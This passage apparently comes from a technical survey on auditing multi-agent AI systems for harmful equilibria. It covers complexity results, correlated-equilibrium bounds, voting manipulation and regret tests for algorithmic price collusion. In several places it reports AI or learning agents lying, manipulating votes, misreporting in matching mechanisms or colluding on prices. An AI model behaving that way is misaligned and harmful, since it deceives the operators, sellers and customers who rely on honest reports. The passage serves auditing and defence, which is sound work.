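The problem is even harder when the agents have too many actions to list. In a Boolean game, each agent sets some true-or-false variables and wants a certain formula to be true. An agent with 100 variables has $2^{100}$ actions. *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games* (Ianovski, 2016) proves that it is NEXP-complete to decide whether a two-agent Boolean game has an equilibrium that guarantees the agents given payoffs. It is also NEXP-complete to decide whether such a game has an equilibrium that satisfies a given formula, such as "agent 1 lies and agent 2 covers for it".

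NEXP is like NP, but with certificates that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Certificates can be that long here because a mixed strategy may need a separate probability for each of the $2^{100}$ actions. Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2012) note in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games* that NEXP is known to differ from P. The conclusion that no polynomial-time check works for every Boolean game therefore doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, and would hold even if P equalled NP.

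An auditor could instead check whether a proposed mixed profile is an equilibrium, but this can also be hard. Suppose 300 agents each toss a coin, and one of them wants some formula to be true. Its expected payoff is the fraction of the $2^{300}$ outcomes that satisfy the formula. To find that fraction exactly, the auditor has to count the satisfying outcomes, and then has to rule out every profitable deviation. Ianovski proves that when the number of agents is unlimited, the problem is hard for coNP$^{\#\text{P}}$, a class that combines these two difficulties.

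An auditor who tolerates small errors can avoid part of this difficulty by sampling. About 18,400 random outcomes are enough to estimate one payoff to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, so the auditor can estimate the payoff of every alternative if each agent has only a few. Sampling does not help the auditor find the best of $2^{100}$ alternatives.

Assuming less rational agents doesn't necessarily make the problem easier. *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) considers profiles in which no agent randomises or plays its worst action. For games given as circuits, deciding whether such a profile exists is as hard as deciding whether there is a Nash equilibrium without randomisation. *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* (Rubinstein, 2018) shows that finding any approximate equilibrium can be PPAD-hard in large succinct games, so the agents may be unable to compute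 one.

### Stability against coalitions

A Nash equilibrium has to withstand deviations by one agent at a time. In a *strong* Nash equilibrium, no group of agents can change its actions together so that every member gains. *Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello, 2011) shows that deciding whether a strong equilibrium without randomisation exists is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, as is Hyland's question about equilibria that fit a partial observation. Deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists means determining whether there is a profile such that, for every joint deviation from it, at least one member of the group does not gain.

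The problem is easy when the auditor has a full payoff table. If each agent's payoff depends only on a few neighbours and the network of these dependencies has no cycles, the auditor can check a given profile in polynomial time, but deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is still NP-complete. Greco and Scarcello show that deciding existence is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard when agents can randomise.

An auditor usually has a particular profile in mind, such as everyone reporting honestly. One profitable joint deviation proves that the profile is not a strong equilibrium. To show that it is one for the 20-agent scheduler, at one profile of true urgencies, the auditor must rule out $11^{20}-1$ deviations, or about $6.7 \times 10^{20}$. Limiting coalitions to at most two agents leaves 19,200, which a computer can check quickly.

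Passing this check does not rule out collusion with side payments. In the second-price auction with values 10, 7 and 4, honest bidding is a strong equilibrium because only one agent can win the hour, so in any group of two or more, at least one member gains nothing directly. But the top two bidders can profit if the second bidder bids zero and they share the saving. To detect this, the auditor has to check whether colluding raises the group's combined payoff. A strong equilibrium may also be harmful itself, as when no group of sellers wants to leave a price-fixing agreement.

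### Interactions without a fixed end

Agents that meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other, so an auditor has to consider their behaviour over time. Rational verification is the problem of checking whether a property holds in the runs of a system that agents could produce in equilibrium. In *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022) model the system as a set of states, where the agents' joint actions determine the next state. Each agent's strategy is a finite-state machine that does not randomise.

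The agents' goals and the property to check can be written in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $\mathbf{G}$ means "always from now on" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point from now on", so $\mathbf{GF}\,s_i$ means that the scheduler serves agent $i$ infinitely many times. Suppose there are three agents, and each agent $i$ has the goal $\mathbf{GF}\,s_i$. To find out whether two of them could shut out the third, an auditor would check whether some Nash equilibrium satisfies $\lnot\mathbf{GF}\,s_3$.

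For goals and properties expressed in this logic, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete and therefore provably outside P. The time needed can grow like $2^{2^n}$, which exceeds $10^{308}$ at $n = 10$.

Gutierrez and colleagues obtain better results by restricting the formulas to a form called GR(1):

$$(\mathbf{GF}\,\psi_1 \land \dots \land \mathbf{GF}\,\psi_m) \rightarrow (\mathbf{GF}\,\varphi_1 \land \dots \land \mathbf{GF}\,\varphi_k).$$

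Some specifications have the form "if certain conditions keep recurring, so do certain others". "Agent 3 is eventually shut out for good" fits this form because it is equivalent to "if agent 3 is served again and again, then something impossible happens again and again". "Some agent lies at least once" also fits if the model includes a flag that stays on after the first lie.

If both the goals and the property have this form, the auditor can look for a harmful equilibrium as follows:

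1. Choose a set of agents whose goals will fail.
2. For each of them, find the states from which the other agents can stop it from ever achieving its goal.
3. Look for an endless path that has the harmful property and achieves the remaining agents' goals, and on which any deviation by a failing agent leads to a state where the others can punish it.

If such a path exists, it is an equilibrium for everyone to follow it and to punish any failing agent that leaves it. The complexity for different goals and properties is:

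| Agents' goals | Property to check | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal logic | Temporal logic | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | Temporal logic | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time for a fixed number of agents |
| Long-run average payoff | Temporal logic | PSPACE-complete |
| Long-run average payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though solving them may take exponential time. The polynomial-time result also needs some caution, because step 1 involves trying about a million sets when there are 20 agents. The model also lists the next state for every combination of actions, which for the scheduler means $6.7 \times 10^{20}$ entries per state.

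*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) presents EVE, a software tool for the general problem. EVE takes a model of the agents and a temporal formula and checks whether the formula holds in some or every Nash equilibrium. It assumes that every agent sees the whole state, and the problem is undecidable with more than two agents and imperfect information. This is a serious limitation for auditing deception, which usually depends on one agent knowing something that others do not.

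Checking whether known strategies form an equilibrium is much easier. *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) builds a game that tracks the prescribed play alongside a play in which one agent deviates, then looks for a case where the deviator does better. This takes polynomial time for most kinds of goal the paper considers, provided the strategies are finite-state machines. If the auditor instead fixes one agent's strategy and asks whether every rational response by the others is acceptable, the problem is coNP-complete or harder. Under some stricter definitions of rationality, there may be no rational response, so the strategy passes by default. For such cases, the paper proposes checking the responses that come closest to being rational.

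Budgets can make the problem undecidable. In an energy game, an agent succeeds if its balance never falls below zero. An agent that pays for computing with credits might have this goal. Brice (2026) proves in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* that no algorithm can always decide whether such a game has a Nash equilibrium with given payoffs. A search will eventually find one if it exists, but may run forever if none does. Brice also studies equilibria in which no coalition can harm another agent without harming one of its own members, a natural requirement for protocols among agents that do not trust each other. Deciding whether such an equilibrium exists with given payoffs is PSPACE-complete for one standard class of goals and takes exponential time for another.

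### Bounding the harm with a linear program

The auditor can search for the most harmful *correlated* equilibrium instead of the most harmful Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so none can be more harmful than the one this search finds. The conditions for a correlated equilibrium and the expected harm are both linear in the probabilities of the profiles, so the search is a linear program. *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2011) studies this kind of program for the best and worst total payoffs.

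Suppose two agents share a scheduler, and each can report honestly (H) or exaggerate (E). Their payoffs, with agent 1's first, are:

| | Agent 2: H | Agent 2: E |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: H | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Agent 1: E | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

An agent gains by exaggerating if the other is honest, but the scheduler wastes the hour if both exaggerate. The auditor wants to know how often both might exaggerate in equilibrium. Let $x_{HH}$, $x_{HE}$, $x_{EH}$ and $x_{EE}$ be the probabilities of the four profiles, where H means honest, E means exaggerate, and agent 1's action comes first.

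When agent 1 receives the recommendation to exaggerate, obeying gains it 1 if agent 2 is honest (7 instead of 6) and loses it 2 if agent 2 exaggerates (0 instead of 2). It has no reason to disobey if $x_{EH} \ge 2x_{EE}$. When told to be honest, it loses 1 by obeying if agent 2 is honest and gains 2 if agent 2 exaggerates, so $2x_{HE} \ge x_{HH}$. With the matching conditions for agent 2, the program is

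$$\begin{aligned}
\max\;& x_{EE}\\
\text{such that}\;& x_{EH} \ge 2x_{EE}, \quad x_{HE} \ge 2x_{EE},\\
& 2x_{HE} \ge x_{HH}, \quad 2x_{EH} \ge x_{HH},\\
& x_{HH}+x_{HE}+x_{EH}+x_{EE} = 1, \quad \text{all } x \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The four probabilities add up to 1, and the first two conditions make $x_{EH}$ and $x_{HE}$ at least $2x_{EE}$ each. So $1 \ge 5x_{EE}$, which means the agents exaggerate together at most 1/5 of the time. A correlated equilibrium can reach this bound, because all the conditions hold when each profile with one exaggerator has probability 2/5 and the profile with two has probability 1/5.

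This game is small enough that we can also find all its Nash equilibria. In two of them, one agent always exaggerates and the other never does. In the third, each is honest with probability $\tfrac23$. An honest report then earns $6 \cdot \tfrac23 + 2 \cdot \tfrac13 = \tfrac{14}{3}$, and an exaggerated one earns $7 \cdot \tfrac23 = \tfrac{14}{3}$, so neither agent can gain by changing. Both exaggerate with probability $\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac13 = \tfrac19$, the highest probability in any Nash equilibrium of this game.

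If the operator tolerates both agents exaggerating 25 per cent of the time, the bound of 20 per cent certifies every equilibrium. If the limit is 15 per cent, the program cannot certify the scheduler, although every Nash equilibrium would pass. That failure could still be a useful warning, because AI agents that see the same price feed or share a random seed could coordinate on the correlated equilibrium and both exaggerate 20 per cent of the time.

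The bound also applies to the long-run play of learning agents with no external regret, because correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide when each agent has only two actions. If each agent's external regret is at most $r$, the right-hand sides of the first two conditions each fall by $r$, and both agents exaggerate in at most $(1+2r)/5$ of the rounds. When $r = 0.1$, the limit is 24 per cent.

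The auditor can reuse the conditions with different objectives. Maximising $x_{HH}$ shows that both agents are honest at most half of the time in any correlated equilibrium. Maximising the chance that at least one exaggerates gives 1, because one agent always exaggerates in two of the Nash equilibria. Minimising the total payoff gives 7.2, out of a possible 12.

### When the program stays small

The program has one unknown for each profile. For a scheduler with three agents and 11 possible reports each, it has 1,331 unknowns and 330 conditions, and is easy to solve. With 20 agents, it has only 2,200 conditions but $6.7 \times 10^{20}$ unknowns. Both counts assume that the agents know one another's true urgencies. If urgencies are private, each agent chooses among 285 billion plans, each of which assigns a report to every urgency the agent might have.

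Symmetry can shrink the program. If all agents have the same payoff function and the harm does not depend on which agent does what, swapping agents' names in a correlated equilibrium gives another equilibrium that is equally harmful. The average of all the renamed versions is also an equilibrium. The auditor then needs only one unknown for each possible tally of how many agents make each report, or about 30 million for the 20-agent scheduler. The program's size also stays polynomial for some games in which agents affect only a few neighbours, if the network is close to a tree.

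For other games, Jiang and Leyton-Brown use the program's dual, a second linear program whose solution gives the same bound. It sets a price $y^i_{ab} \ge 0$ for each possible switch by agent $i$ from action $a$ to action $b$. If $h(s)$ is the harm at profile $s$, then for *any* such prices, the expected harm in a correlated equilibrium is at most

$$\max_s \Big[\, h(s) + \sum_i \sum_b y^i_{s_i b}\,\big(u_i(s) - u_i(b, s_{-i})\big) \Big].$$

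Each added term is an agent's gain from not switching, multiplied by a nonnegative weight. In a correlated equilibrium, the average of these terms cannot be negative, so adding them cannot lower the average harm. The average of the bracketed expression cannot exceed its largest value, so the average harm cannot exceed that value either.

For the two-agent scheduler, let the price be $y$ for either agent's switch from E to H and zero for other switches. The bracket equals $1 - 4y$ when both agents exaggerate, $y$ when one does, and 0 when neither does. Setting $y = 1/5$ makes the first two values equal and gives the bound of 1/5. Setting $y = 1/4$ gives a looser but still valid bound of 1/4. The prices are thus a certificate, provided the auditor can find the profile with the largest bracket.

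Finding that profile is the main difficulty in a large game. Jiang and Leyton-Brown show that if it can be found in polynomial time, the whole program can be solved in polynomial time. This is possible, for example, when payoffs are sums of two-agent interactions and the network of interactions is a tree. They also give a polynomial-time method for coarse correlated equilibria when each agent chooses one resource, such as a processor, and its payoff depends only on how many others choose the same one. Finding the optimal correlated equilibrium is NP-hard for general networks and for agents that choose several resources.

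Checking is sometimes easier for markets. Barman and Ligett give an efficient approximation algorithm for games in which each agent's payoff depends on its own action and a short summary of everyone's actions, such as total output. This can include firms competing on quantity or price. The algorithm finds an approximate correlated equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the highest possible, so it can estimate how much sellers could profit from coordinating.

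### Smoothness bounds for large systems

If the linear program is too large, the auditor may be able to prove a bound on the total cost or payoff without computing any equilibrium. Let $C_i(s)$ be agent $i$'s cost at profile $s$ and $C(s)$ the total. A game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth if, for every two profiles $s$ and $s^*$,

$$\sum_i C_i(s^*_i, s_{-i}) \le \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s).$$

The left side adds up what each agent would pay if it alone switched from $s$ to its action in $s^*$. In a Nash equilibrium $s$, no agent would lower its cost by switching, so the left side is at least $C(s)$. If $s^*$ is the profile with the lowest total cost and $\mu$ is below 1, rearranging gives

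$$C(s) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\, C(s^*).$$

The argument only compares each agent's cost with its cost under one fixed action, and the same comparison defines a coarse correlated equilibrium. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that the bound therefore also covers every coarse correlated equilibrium. The bound weakens only slightly if agents can gain a little by deviating.

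Suppose each agent sends its job to one of several processors and waits for a time equal to the number of jobs there. If a processor has $x$ jobs in equilibrium and would have $y$ in the best assignment, each of those $y$ agents would wait at most $x+1$ after switching to it. For all non-negative whole numbers,

$$y(x+1) \le \tfrac53 y^2 + \tfrac13 x^2.$$

The total wait at a processor is the square of its number of jobs, so summing this inequality over all processors shows that the game is $(5/3, 1/3)$-smooth. The total wait in equilibrium is therefore at most 2.5 times the minimum, for any number of agents. *Learning in Games* (2016) gives the same bound for a wider class of congestion games whose delays grow linearly. A similar argument applies to auctions, with the value of the outcome in place of the total wait. The best possible value is at most 1.58 times the equilibrium value in a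 first-price auction of one item, and at most 2 times in an all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids.

These auction bounds apply to agents with low regret whose values stay the same from round to round. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (2015) extends them to values drawn afresh each round. Some games satisfy only a weaker version of smoothness. For these games, *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (2012) proves the bound for correlated equilibria but not for coarse correlated equilibria, so an auditor would need evidence that the agents have low swap regret, not just low external regret. If the ordinary smoothness bound is too loose, *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) offers a generalised version that also covers coarse correlated equilibria.

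A smoothness bound limits the total loss but does not show who bears it or whether anyone lied. When the two highest bidders in the second-price auction collude, the hour still goes to the agent that values it most. The auction would therefore meet even a bound that allows no loss of efficiency, although the seller loses 3.

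## When the agents are computationally limited too

Most of the evidence from voting rules and markets is against relying on agents' computational limits to keep them honest, although a version of the argument works in cryptography. The argument is that if exploiting a rule means solving an NP-hard problem, an agent with an ordinary computer might as well be honest. An auditor who has looked for a profitable lie and found none could then expect the agents to find none either, so the difficulty of the auditor's search would itself be a safeguard.

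### Voting rules that resist manipulation

Suppose five agents vote on which of three jobs, A, B or C, to run first. Under the Borda rule, each agent's ranking gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its last. The first four agents have given A 5 points, B 6 and C 1. The fifth prefers A, then B, then C. If it votes honestly, A and B tie at 7 points, but if it falsely ranks B last, A wins 7 to 6.

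Other voting rules have the same weakness. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more candidates, every rule that picks a single winner rewards a false ranking for some combination of voters' preferences, unless one voter dictates the result or some candidate can never win. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proposed choosing a rule under which a useful lie exists but is too hard to compute.

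Many familiar voting rules don't qualify. Under Borda and several rules based on head-to-head contests, a voter who knows the other votes can use a greedy method. It puts its favourite first, then fills each lower place with any candidate that can go there without stopping the favourite from winning. If no remaining candidate can go in the next place, no ranking would have made the favourite win.

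Filling in a false ranking one place at a time fails under a rule called second-order Copeland, which resembles the tie-breaking rules of some chess federations. Each candidate's score is its head-to-head wins minus its losses, and a tie goes to the candidate whose beaten opponents have the highest total score. The method fails because moving one candidate up the ranking can help a rival that has beaten it. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that deciding whether any false ranking would help the voter is NP-complete, even if the voter knows every other vote. They also concede that real elections might be easy to manipulate and that good heuristics might exist.

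### Asking only that no agent knows a better report

A related idea is to require only that no agent can *find* a better report with its computing power. An operator can sometimes guarantee this without knowing how much computing power the agents have.

Suppose a scheduler uses a quick heuristic because the best schedule is too hard to find. It uses the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism to charge each agent an amount calculated without that agent's report, minus the value that the others get from the schedule. An agent's payoff is then the schedule's total value minus something it cannot influence, so lying helps it only if the lie leads the heuristic to a better schedule. For example, if honest reports lead to a schedule worth 40 credits, but agent 1 discovers that claiming an urgency of 9 instead of 6 leads to one worth 50, it would gain 10 credits by lying.

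The operator can remove this temptation by letting each agent attach a program that proposes other inputs for the heuristic. The scheduler tries these inputs too, values each resulting schedule using the agents' actual reports, and keeps the best. Agent 1 can now report 6, propose 9, and gain the same 10 credits. A more capable agent just makes better proposals, so this protection doesn't depend on any problem being hard. But it works only with this kind of charge, and it doesn't prevent collusion.

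### How often manipulation is easy

The single transferable vote (STV), a widely used voting rule, is NP-hard to manipulate. It repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to their next choice. In *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, Walsh (2010) ran a program on millions of test elections to check whether one voter could make a chosen candidate win. Almost every case was easy to compute. With 128 voters and 128 candidates, the program took about three minutes on average on an ordinary desktop computer, while an earlier algorithm took nearly two hours.

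The known worst-case bound for $m$ candidates grows as $1.62^m$, which exceeds $10^{26}$ at 128 candidates. In Walsh's random elections with a fixed number of voters, the computation grew only as about $1.008^m$. Votes from a panel of NASA scientists and a university hiring committee were also easy to analyse. A single voter could rarely change the result of a large election, so the program often established that no lie would work. These findings also help the auditor, but only when checking one voter at one profile.

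Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010), in *AI's War on Manipulation*, survey theoretical results that support the same conclusion. For a large class of rules with $n$ voters, a coalition much larger than $\sqrt n$ can almost always change the result, while one much smaller than $\sqrt n$ almost never can. Under Borda, if a coalition could succeed, a greedy method finds a successful manipulation with at most one extra member. If all rankings are equally likely, even a random lie has a non-negligible chance of success under any rule that treats candidates alike and is not close to a dictatorship. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) cites a later extension to rules that favour some candidates, and concludes that computational hardness is an ineffective barrier to manipulation in many settings.

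These results do not rule out hard cases. Real votes are correlated, and *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) notes that many of the theorems concern very large electorates. Walsh found hard cases under a rule in which each voter vetoes one candidate. They arose when a coalition had weighted votes, the other votes were highly correlated and the election was finely balanced. Adding a single uncorrelated voter made these cases easy.

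### The agent has less to search

In the 20-agent scheduler, the auditor has to rule out about $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ possible lies, while an agent that can guess what the other 19 will report has only ten to try. Certifying the perverse scheduler with a logical formula hidden in its rules is coNP-complete, but the fourth agent has only one possible lie, and if it knows the other reports, it can run the rules once to see whether that lie would help it.

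Hardness can therefore restrain an agent only if the agent has too many possible reports of its own to try, as when it ranks many candidates, bids on bundles of items or writes free text. Even then, an agent that plays repeatedly can learn which lies benefit it without understanding the rules. Google's Poirot system, for example, learned which bid reductions were profitable by making them.

In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically under eight voting rules, with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received its own voter's preferences and partial information, such as who would win each head-to-head contest, and was trained on examples labelled with the best ranking to submit.

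With two of the three methods of generating votes, large enough networks learned to profit from manipulating all eight rules. These included Nanson's rule, which is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow. That hardness offers little protection in a small committee, because six candidates can be ranked in only 720 ways. In the third method, voters prefer candidates close to them on a two-dimensional map, and even the best networks could not profit under Nanson's rule or two others. Some rules required larger networks than others, which suggests that more capable agents may be able to manipulate rules that today's agents cannot.

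STV resisted manipulation by the networks fairly well. A voter with full information could gain more by lying under STV than under some of the other rules, but the networks achieved only part of that gain. Walsh's program easily finds profitable lies when it can see every vote, so the protection seems to come from ignorance of the other votes rather than from NP-hardness. AI agents that share a supplier or a log might know more about each other's votes.

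An agent that searches badly may still lie. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested language-model agents under two rules for pairing them with partners. Under the simpler rule, the Boston mechanism, agents that misreported got better partners. Under the more complex EADA rule, agents still misreported but often ended up with worse partners, even where a profitable lie was possible. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) presents a benchmark that computes the result of every possible ballot, then checks whether a model misses a profitable lie or attempts one where none exists.

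### Does competition depend on P ≠ NP?

A similar argument applies to collusion. Sellers who agree on high prices can each gain by undercutting the others, so the agreement lasts only if they can detect and punish cheating. Maymin (2026), in *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP*, argues that detection is usually too hard. In his model, demand depends on a hidden state, and after each round every firm sees all prices and sales. To detect cheating, the firms must determine whether some hidden state, plus random noise, could explain the data if every firm had kept to the agreement.

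Maymin proves that this problem is NP-hard by turning a logical formula into a market. The hidden state sets the variables, and each firm sells one extra unit if the state makes its clause true. His main theorem then has two parts. If P = NP, sufficiently patient firms can sustain collusive prices in equilibrium. If P ≠ NP and the market also meets a hardness condition, they cannot, and prices fall to the competitive level. The condition is that every efficient randomised algorithm $\mathcal A$, given data from that market, satisfies

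$$\Pr[\mathcal A \text{ solves the detection problem}] \;\le\; \tfrac12 + \nu(n),$$

where $n$ is the length of the market's description and $\nu(n)$ shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/n$. In other words, no fast method does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

This condition is much stronger than P ≠ NP, which concerns only the worst case, so the "if" in the title doesn't follow from P ≠ NP alone. Maymin argues that almost all demand functions meet the condition, but his argument starts from worst-case hardness, which doesn't imply that typical cases are hard. The "only if" is also doubtful. If P = NP, the theorem shows that a collusive equilibrium exists, but always charging the competitive price remains an equilibrium.

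A more basic problem is that the firms see one another's prices. If they agree on one fixed price, they can detect cheating by comparing each price with it. Maymin's hardness proof uses such an agreement, but the hard task in the proof is deciding whether a made-up set of sales figures could occur. Firms in a real market don't face that task, because their sales figures have already occurred.

Maymin's two-firm example can be used to show how little computation this takes. Each firm sells $a - p + \tfrac12 p'$ units, where $p$ is its own price, $p'$ is its rival's, and $a$ is 10 or 4 with equal probability. Each unit costs 1 to supply. Firms that cannot see $a$ plan for its average, 7, so neither has to work out the state of demand. The competitive price is then 5.33, which earns each firm about 18.8 per round, while an agreed price of 7.50 earns each 21.1. A cheat does best by charging 5.88,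 which earns it an extra 2.6 in that round. If both firms then return to the competitive price for good, the cheat loses 2.3 in every later round. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if a firm values the next round's profit at 53 per cent or more of this round's.

The argument is stronger where prices are secret, as in negotiated contracts, because firms must infer cheating from sales. But they don't need an exact answer. Maymin argues that patient firms can sustain partial collusion with a detector that is right more than half the time, and acknowledges that firms might follow simple rules such as matching the market leader's price. Q-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, can also reach high prices in simulations without solving any NP-hard problem. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a market's complexity as evidence of competition. Complexity also makes it harder for the auditor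 to tell collusion from a change in demand.

### Can limited agents reach an equilibrium?

If agents cannot find an equilibrium, a proof that every equilibrium is harmless may be of little use for predicting what they will do. The same difficulty can arise with the much weaker requirement in *Avoiding the Worst* that no agent plays its worst action.

A game in which three agents each pick 0, 1 or 2 shows where the difficulty comes from. Each agent's payoff is the remainder when the sum of the three choices plus the agent's own number (1, 2 or 3) is divided by 3. The payoffs are always 0, 1 and 2 in some order. The agent that gets 0 would do better with either other choice, so one agent is always playing its worst action. The hardness proof creates one such group of agents for each variable in a formula, and gives every agent a large bonus when the groups' choices make the formula true. All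 the agents can avoid their worst actions only if the formula can be made true.

The problem becomes much easier if the condition may fail for a few agents. With 11 possible reports, a random report is an agent's worst with probability at most 1/11. In a random profile of the 20-agent scheduler, at least 18 agents therefore avoid their worst report on average, and trying a few dozen profiles will probably find one where 18 agents avoid it. For best reports, the same method guarantees only one agent in 20. Finding a profile that satisfies a larger share of the agents is NP-hard in general, for both worst and best reports. The problem is also easy when agents have many actions and affect few others. For example, 28 actions are enough if each agent's payoff depends on at most three neighbours.

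*Avoiding the Worst* concludes that predictions in which every agent responds sensibly may be implausible, because the agents, or someone advising them, would have to solve an intractable problem. This is another worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the agents in a particular scheduler will fail to reach equilibrium. But an auditor of a large system should treat equilibrium as an assumption that needs evidence from logs or simulations. That assumption is most plausible when honesty is each agent's best choice whatever the others do, because each agent can then respond well without predicting the others. Bounds that cover coarse correlated equilibria are also safer, since simple learning rules reach those quickly.

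### When an auditor may rely on hardness

In cryptography, a designer can pick a hard problem at random, such as finding a secret exponent, and rely on attackers failing on nearly every instance. Those assumptions can fail too, but they concern typical cases. To rely on hardness in a similar way, an auditor would have to assume or establish four things about the agents:

- The hard problem is the one the agent faces, which is to find a good lie in its own situation with what it knows about the others.
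- The problem is hard on the inputs that the system really produces, even for an agent that would settle for any gain above ε.
- Agents cannot avoid the problem by experimenting over many rounds, pooling information or copying a lie that someone else has found. A developer could search for months and then give the result to every copy of its agent.
- The agents' computing power and algorithms stay within a stated limit for as long as the certificate is valid.

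None of the voting or pricing results above establishes all four. An auditor can still search for profitable lies with the strongest available models, giving them more information and computing time than the deployed agents will have, and report the outcome, for example that they found no lie worth more than ε. This supports a claim about agents that search no better than those models, so the auditor should repeat the search when a stronger model comes out.

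## Auditing logs for collusion with regret tests

A regulator who suspects pricing algorithms of colluding may have only their logs to examine, and the logs may contain no agreement. US courts generally require evidence that competitors agreed to fix prices, usually through overt communication. Two algorithms that learn by trial and error to keep prices high leave no such evidence. The economist Mallesh Pai, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), says that regulators find it very hard to intervene without a threat or agreement to point to.

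*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes testing whether a seller could have earned more given the conditions it faced, which logs can help answer, instead of asking whether sellers colluded. If it could not have, it was responding competitively to its market, whatever the other sellers were doing. A seller that could have earned more round after round was either colluding or pricing badly.

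In the main example, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2. One buyer arrives each round, with a value for each seller's product drawn at random between 0 and 1. The buyer picks the product whose value exceeds its price by more, or buys nothing if both prices are above those values. If each seller charges the best price given the other's, the prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. If they collude, they can charge about 0.60 and 0.66.

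Collusion raises the first seller's average profit from about 0.159 to 0.171 per round, and the second's from 0.114 to 0.120. But while its rival charges 0.66, the first seller could earn 0.177 by cutting its own price to 0.52. Its regret is therefore about 0.006 per round.

The calculation holds the rival's prices fixed, so a seller cannot justify a high price by arguing that a cut would start a price war. In Maymin's two-firm market, each firm would have a regret of 2.6 per round at the agreed price, even if the threat of a price war made undercutting unprofitable.

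### Why external regret is too weak

Sellers may have good reasons to vary their prices, and even to vary them together. Hotels in a business district, for example, can all charge more on weekdays because they know demand is higher. An audit should allow this, so it has to compare each price with alternatives in the rounds where the seller used that price, as swap regret does. External regret compares the whole record with one fixed price and can miss collusion.

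Suppose a seller can charge a high, medium or low price (H, M or L), and its log covers ten rounds:

| Rounds | Price posted | H would pay | M would pay | L would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | H | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 6–10 | L | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The seller earned 15 in the first five rounds and 25 in the last five, for a total of 40. It would have earned 20 by always charging H, 30 by always charging M and 25 by always charging L. Its total external regret is 30 − 40 = −10, so it passes a test for external regret. But replacing H with M in the first five rounds would have earned it 5 more, so its total swap regret is 5, or 0.5 per round. The external regret test misses this loss because the seller gained more by charging L instead of M in the last five rounds than it lost by charging H instead of M in the first five.

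Hartline and colleagues give an example in the two-seller market. The first seller can tell when a buyer values both products at 0.5 or less. It charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. It earns about 0.178 per round, slightly more than the 0.177 it could earn with the best single price, so its external regret is negative. But it would earn another 0.013 per round by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66.

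External regret can fail even when no seller has private information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, construct a market in which two sellers without costs can each charge 1, 2 or 3. Leaving out some tiny adjustments that break ties, their average profits per round are as follows, with seller 1's first:

| | Seller 2 charges 1 | Seller 2 charges 2 | Seller 2 charges 3 |
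|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 charges 1 | 0.615, 0.385 | 0.850, 0.300 | 0.872, 0.385 |
| Seller 1 charges 2 | 0.770, 0.615 | 1.230, 0.770 | 1.700, 0.450 |
| Seller 1 charges 3 | 0.615, 0.795 | 1.155, 1.230 | 1.845, 1.155 |

In the most profitable correlated equilibrium, both sellers charge 2. Suppose seller 2 uses a method such as exponential weights, which favours whichever price would have earned the most so far. Seller 1 charges 1 for 1,000 rounds, and seller 2 learns to charge 1 as well. Seller 1 then charges 3 for 1,100 rounds. Seller 2's best response is now 2, but over the first 1,000 rounds a price of 3 would have earned 85 more than a price of 2. That lead shrinks by only 0.075 per round, so seller 2 soon switches to 3 and stays there.

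Seller 1 earns about 1.26 per round on average and seller 2 about 0.79, compared with 1.23 and 0.77 in equilibrium. Neither would have earned more by charging any single price in every round, so both pass a test for external regret. Both would fail a strict test for swap regret, because seller 1 would have earned more by charging 2 whenever it charged 1, and seller 2 by charging 2 whenever it charged 3. Customers are harmed only slightly in this example, since they pay about 2.05 on average instead of 2, but they pay 3 in more than half of the rounds.

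### From the log to a verdict

For each round, the log must contain the price the seller posted, the demand it saw at that price, and the probability with which its algorithm would have posted each possible price. The auditor doesn't need the source code, the seller's exact cost, or the rivals' prices. But it must trust that the seller drew its prices with the stated probabilities, which Hartline and colleagues say cryptography could establish.

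The audit has five steps:

1. Estimate the demand at every possible price in every round.
2. For an assumed cost, calculate the average gain from replacing each price with each other price.
3. Take the best replacement for each price, and add up the gains. This is the estimated swap regret.
4. Search the range of plausible costs for the one that gives the lowest regret.
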